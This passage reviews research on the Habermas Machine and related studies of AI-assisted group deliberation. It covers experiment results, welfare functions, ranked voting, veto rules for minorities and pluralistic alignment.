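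Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who discussed nine questions, including ones on immigration and Brexit, in three weekly online sessions. Participants' positions again converged. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit changed little. The researchers tested whether a slant in the machine's statements could explain the shifts and found no evidence that it did. The study extends the findings beyond participants from crowdsourcing sites and to some topics that the 2022 screening probably excluded, but largely the same team ran it.

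### Later experiments

Researchers have not yet run the same test on newer models. In a 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues noted that there was little empirical work on whether language models help people deliberate. The experiments since then have used different tasks, and their results are mixed.

The paper closest in spirit to DeepMind's is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which puts the AI inside a live conversation. In groups of three, 879 people chatted by text for five minutes and then divided real donations among charities. A language model facilitated some of the chats. The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, and the second compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one.

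There was little room for improvement, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after the first round's discussion. Groups that agreed more also had more say over where the money went, and people dividing a budget can split the difference, which is harder to do with a question such as whether to ban smoking at home. The result is therefore compatible with the Habermas Machine's, but it suggests that people who can talk to each other may get part of the machine's benefit without it.

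Participants in the same study often said they liked the facilitators because everyone felt included, yet their shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. The facilitators also changed where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less under one facilitation style than with no facilitator, apparently because the models kept restating unusual proposals and so gave them more weight. Parisi and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure outcomes separately from satisfaction. The 2022 evaluations measured agreement with a statement, which is closer to an outcome, but they too relied on what participants said minutes after reading it.

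AI may help more before the conversation starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had some of 1,173 US participants think through an issue with a chatbot that took no side, then discuss it in small groups, where they had to find common ground themselves. Their discussions scored higher on a standard index of deliberation quality than those of people who had reflected alone or not at all, especially where the group disagreed. The effects were small to moderate (about 0.3 standard deviations).

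The evidence on how newer models treat minority opinions is less reassuring than the evidence on the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions, and found that they consistently under-represented minority positions. The models summarised large collections of opinions, and there was no critique stage in which a minority could object. A small model trained on 3,600 human judgements scored the summaries, because general-purpose models' ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4.

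Blair and Larson rebuilt the Habermas Machine with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and used language models instead of people to do the scoring. They found that generating more candidates brought no clear improvement, and 50 did about as well as one. This would weaken the case for reranking if it held for human ratings, but the 2022 participants preferred the best of 16 candidates to a single draft.

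Agreement is also harder to interpret when AI agents replace the participants. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform, named after the Habermas Machine, where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for their users. Opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agreement among such opinions would be easy to reach, but it would be little evidence that the users agree.

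## Combining preferences and aligning AI with plural values

Reranking lets the system's operator decide how much weight to give a dissatisfied group member. Bakker and colleagues tested whether this choice affected the people who read the statements.

### Three welfare functions, no reliable difference

In this experiment, the system chose statements using three welfare functions (utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian), and participants rated the statements. Bakker and colleagues then used the ratings to calculate each group's welfare under all three functions. If the choice of function mattered, the statements chosen with each function should have scored highest on that function. For example, the Rawlsian choice should have left the least satisfied member happier than the utilitarian choice did. None of the three functions showed the expected advantage.

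Three pairs of functions and three measures make nine comparisons. Only one had a 95% interval that excluded chance, and in that one the utilitarian statements beat the Rawlsian ones on the Rawlsian measure, the opposite of what you would expect. One interval excluding chance is not very surprising, because if the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of getting at least one by luck.

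The researchers think the three functions led to similar outcomes partly because choosing by the mean already raised the lowest ratings, as they had found in the main evaluation.

Prediction error may be part of the explanation too. Suppose the reward model's errors for different people are independent and have typical size $\sigma$. Averaging over five people reduces the error to $\sigma/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45\sigma$. The minimum depends on a single prediction, so when one person is clearly the least satisfied, it has the full error. Rawlsian selection could then miss the statement that is really best for that person more often than utilitarian selection does. The 16 candidates may also have been too alike for the choice of function to matter much.

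The result shows that choosing between welfare functions gave no reliable control over who benefits in this system with these participants, not that the choice is unimportant.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal, meaning that the size of the gap between two scores is informative, and that scores are comparable between people. The way they trained the reward model supports this only in part. (What follows is an inference from the training method, not a finding of the paper.)

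Adding a constant to all of one person's scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer the original scores to the shifted ones. But a welfare function may treat them differently. Suppose two people, A and B, have these scores for statements X and Y:

| Scores | Statement | A | B | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
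| 3 added to B's scores | X | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 added to B's scores | Y | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

The shift raises the mean of both statements by 1.5, so choosing by the mean still gives X. Choosing by the minimum gives Y before the shift and X after it, because the worse-off person under both statements changes from B to A, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

Nash welfare is also sensitive to such shifts, and to how the system makes scores positive. If the system replaces each score $u$ with $e^u$, an obvious choice, then multiplying the results ranks the candidates exactly as adding the original scores does, so Nash selection would pick the same candidate as utilitarian selection.

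In practice the shifts are probably not arbitrary. One network scores everybody, and it may well give low scores to any statement that contradicts the opinion it is given. But the training does not require this, and the team's accuracy test could not detect a shift because it only checked how often the model picked the preferred statement from a pair. If some people's scores were shifted relative to others', the minimum would sometimes have protected someone who was not the worst off, which may also have contributed to the null result.

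The mean avoids this problem but still counts a one-point gap between two statements' scores the same for everyone. Under the logistic formula, that gap means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement. The gap measures how predictable the preference is rather than how strongly the person feels. Someone who reliably but slightly prefers one statement could have the same gap as someone who finds the other appalling.

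### From adding scores to ranked voting

In a later review, Tessler and colleagues, including four of the 2022 paper's authors, call the comparability assumption questionable and warn that a system which weighs strength of preference may reward people for exaggerating. Suppose four people each favour one statement by a single point, while a fifth writes so furiously that the reward model predicts a five-point gap the other way. The fifth person's preferred statement then has the higher mean, even though the other four prefer the alternative.

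The Habermas Machine uses only the order of each person's predicted scores. Shifting or stretching one person's scores doesn't change that order, so rankings suit the reward model's training better than sums of scores do. Each person's ranking counts as one vote, however strongly they object to a statement.

To combine the rankings, the system uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other by a majority wins. But majorities can form a circle. Suppose seven people rank three statements:

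- Three people prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two people prefer B to C and C to A.
- Two people prefer C to A and A to B.

A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 5 and the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 4. A is therefore the winner.

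Drafts from one model are often close paraphrases, so Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that would keep very similar statements from splitting the vote. If three of five people support the same compromise but each ranks a different wording of it first, and the other two rank an opposing statement first, counting only first choices would elect the opposing statement with two votes. Under the Schulze method, every wording of the compromise beats the opposing statement by 3 to 2.

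Rankings discard information about how much people like each statement. Suppose three people rate X at 6 and Y at 5, while two rate X at 1 and Y at 5. Y has the higher mean (5 against 4) and the higher minimum (5 against 1), and most people would call it the better compromise. But X wins a majority vote because three of the five people rank it first.

Rankings also leave people some incentive to misrepresent their views. In the review, Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They also report that the reward model and simulated election together contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. Because this finding covers both parts together, it does not show that voting works better than averaging.

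### Protecting minorities from the vote

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The Habermas Machine's statements gave minority opinions some weight on average across many groups, but this does not guarantee that minority opinions will get weight in any particular group.

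They propose a rule based on vetoes, adapted from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in the early 1980s. A coalition $T$ in a group of $n$ people can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set $S$ to it, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of the generator's output that falls in $S$ and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core. With no tolerance, two people out of five can block X if they both prefer more than 60% of what the generator would write. In the example above, they could do so if most drafts resembled Y.

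Chooi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them much like a single option, so the insult would win if a slight majority preferred it. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% of the voters could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of the statements.

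Their algorithm for finding an unblocked statement draws many statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until one is left. By their formulas, 16 random drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one statement that no coalition can block at a tolerance of about 0.19, but working out which one may take many more drafts. In tests on ChatGPT-simulated preferences, the Schulze method could choose statements well outside the core. It is not yet known whether real groups would prefer the veto rule's choices.

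### Fairness while the model writes

The usefulness of a veto depends on the range of statements the generator tends to write. If most drafts lean one way, people on the other side have few alternatives to cite against a statement they dislike. Blair and Larson, who object to applying fairness only to finished statements, call the generator's influence a new form of agenda control. In their review, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for varying its candidates beyond excluding exact duplicates.

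Blair and Larson's word-by-word search brings the welfare function into the writing. For a statement $X$ with words $a_1$ to $a_L$, participant $i$'s utility is

$$U_i(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of each word under a language model prompted with that participant's opinion. The search looks for the statement with the highest minimum utility. In the version called beam search, it keeps the four most promising partial statements, extends each with possible next words and again keeps the best four. Blair and Larson also tried looking several words ahead. A search that judges one word at a time can drift into noncommittal language when no single next word suits everyone, even if a longer phrase with a qualification would.

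They tested the method on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured each statement's perplexity, or how improbable it is, under the model of the participant it fits worst, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four finished statements, 9.67 for a rebuilt Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for the original system's statements.

Beam search has a built-in advantage in this test because it optimises the quantity that the test measures. No people rated the statements. Blair and Larson separately compared the model's estimates with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a somewhat low correlation.

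Their appendix also weakens the practical case for controlling each word. On five further questions, choosing the best of 50 finished statements beat beam search on all three measures: perplexity under the model that wrote the statements (7.43 against 7.84), perplexity under a different model (7.58 against 10.16) and the worst rank that GPT-4.1 predicted any participant would give (3.33 against 5.07). Choosing the best of 50 is a form of reranking that judges each statement by its least satisfied participant. A larger pool of drafts may therefore solve much of the agenda problem without changing how the model writes.

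The theoretical case is stronger, but it applies to lotteries over statements. Blair and Larson choose the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. They prove that no subgroup, given its proportional share of the probability, could design a lottery that made some of its members better off and none worse off. This guarantee holds only before the draw, so a group that wants a single text may still end up with one that many members dislike. Blair and Larson obtained no such guarantee for a single chosen statement.

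### From one group to a general assistant

The same questions arise in pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2022 system as a model for what it calls jury-pluralistic benchmarks. Such a benchmark specifies a jury, obtains or predicts each juror's rating of an AI system's answers, and uses a stated welfare function to combine the ratings.

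Stating the welfare function does not make different jurors' ratings comparable. If a benchmark used the minimum rating, one juror who gave low marks to everything could determine every system's score.

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) use welfare functions during training. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, they learn a separate reward function for each party, then train one policy to maximise the parties' combined welfare. They analyse utilitarian welfare, Nash welfare and a refinement of the Rawlsian rule that compares the second-worst-off party when the worst-off are tied. Unlike reranking, this would build one welfare function into the model.

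Writing a statement for five people is much easier than choosing the values of a general assistant. In the DeepMind experiments, the group consisted of whoever had joined the session, and each member could describe their view and reject the result. An assistant serves millions of people who have never said how it should behave, and affects others who never use it. Someone has to decide whether the people consulted should represent its users, the citizens of one country or everyone it affects. That decision could change the outcome more than the choice between averaging their ratings and using the lowest one.

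Even people on the jury may have less influence than their equal votes suggest, because the reward model may predict their votes wrongly. In the review, Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

There may also be no statement that satisfies everyone, as happened in about 59% of the divided rounds in 2022. Reranking still returns the highest-scoring candidate, however unpopular it is. Because the scores have no fixed zero, they don't reliably show whether that candidate is acceptable or merely the least bad. A small group can reject the statement and remain divided, but an assistant asked about abortion has to respond somehow, and even a refusal affects the person asking.

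Instead of giving a single consensus statement, an assistant can present a range of reasonable answers or answer from a perspective the user chooses, two approaches that Sorensen and colleagues describe. These approaches work when different users can receive different answers, but they do not determine rules that must apply to everyone, such as which dangerous requests an assistant should refuse.

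Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very many people could produce short, bland statements. They propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if two people at every table, 200 in all, shared a view that the first statements left out, that view would not reach the later stages.

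### Whether agreement is the right goal

People can agree on something false. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model specifically for factual accuracy, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They recommend using it within a larger process, similar to that of citizens' assemblies, whose members hear from experts before they decide. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it is not, or use it to justify a decision the group never endorsed.

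A more basic objection is that deliberation should not aim at agreement. It draws on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after. Tessler and colleagues credit him with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that this idea is a poor basis for optimising consensus. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse and does not require deliberation to be organised to produce it. Optimising for consensus may then conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together.

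The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's argument that training data, optimisation targets and aggregation methods all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The 2022 system supports this argument because its scores were based on agreement. A participant who came to understand an opponent's reasons better but still disagreed with the statement counted as a failure.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can express more than one view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In their later review, they describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They want people to treat the output as a proposal to criticise and revise, not as a binding decision.

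This is a good answer to the objection that the method must hide disagreement, but it makes high agreement harder to interpret. Everyone in a divided group might strongly agree with "We disagree about whether to ban smoking at home." A compromise on the ban could get the same ratings, but only it would bring the group closer to a policy.

The reply also leaves part of Volpe's objection unanswered, because participants in these experiments reasoned with a machine, not with one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post about the Habermas Machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. In their review, Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation gives up some of the trust and empathy that can develop in person, though it may also make people more willing to say what they think. They leave open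 whether a proposal needs such trust to last. People who endorse the same proposal may still struggle to carry it out together if they have no reason to trust one another.
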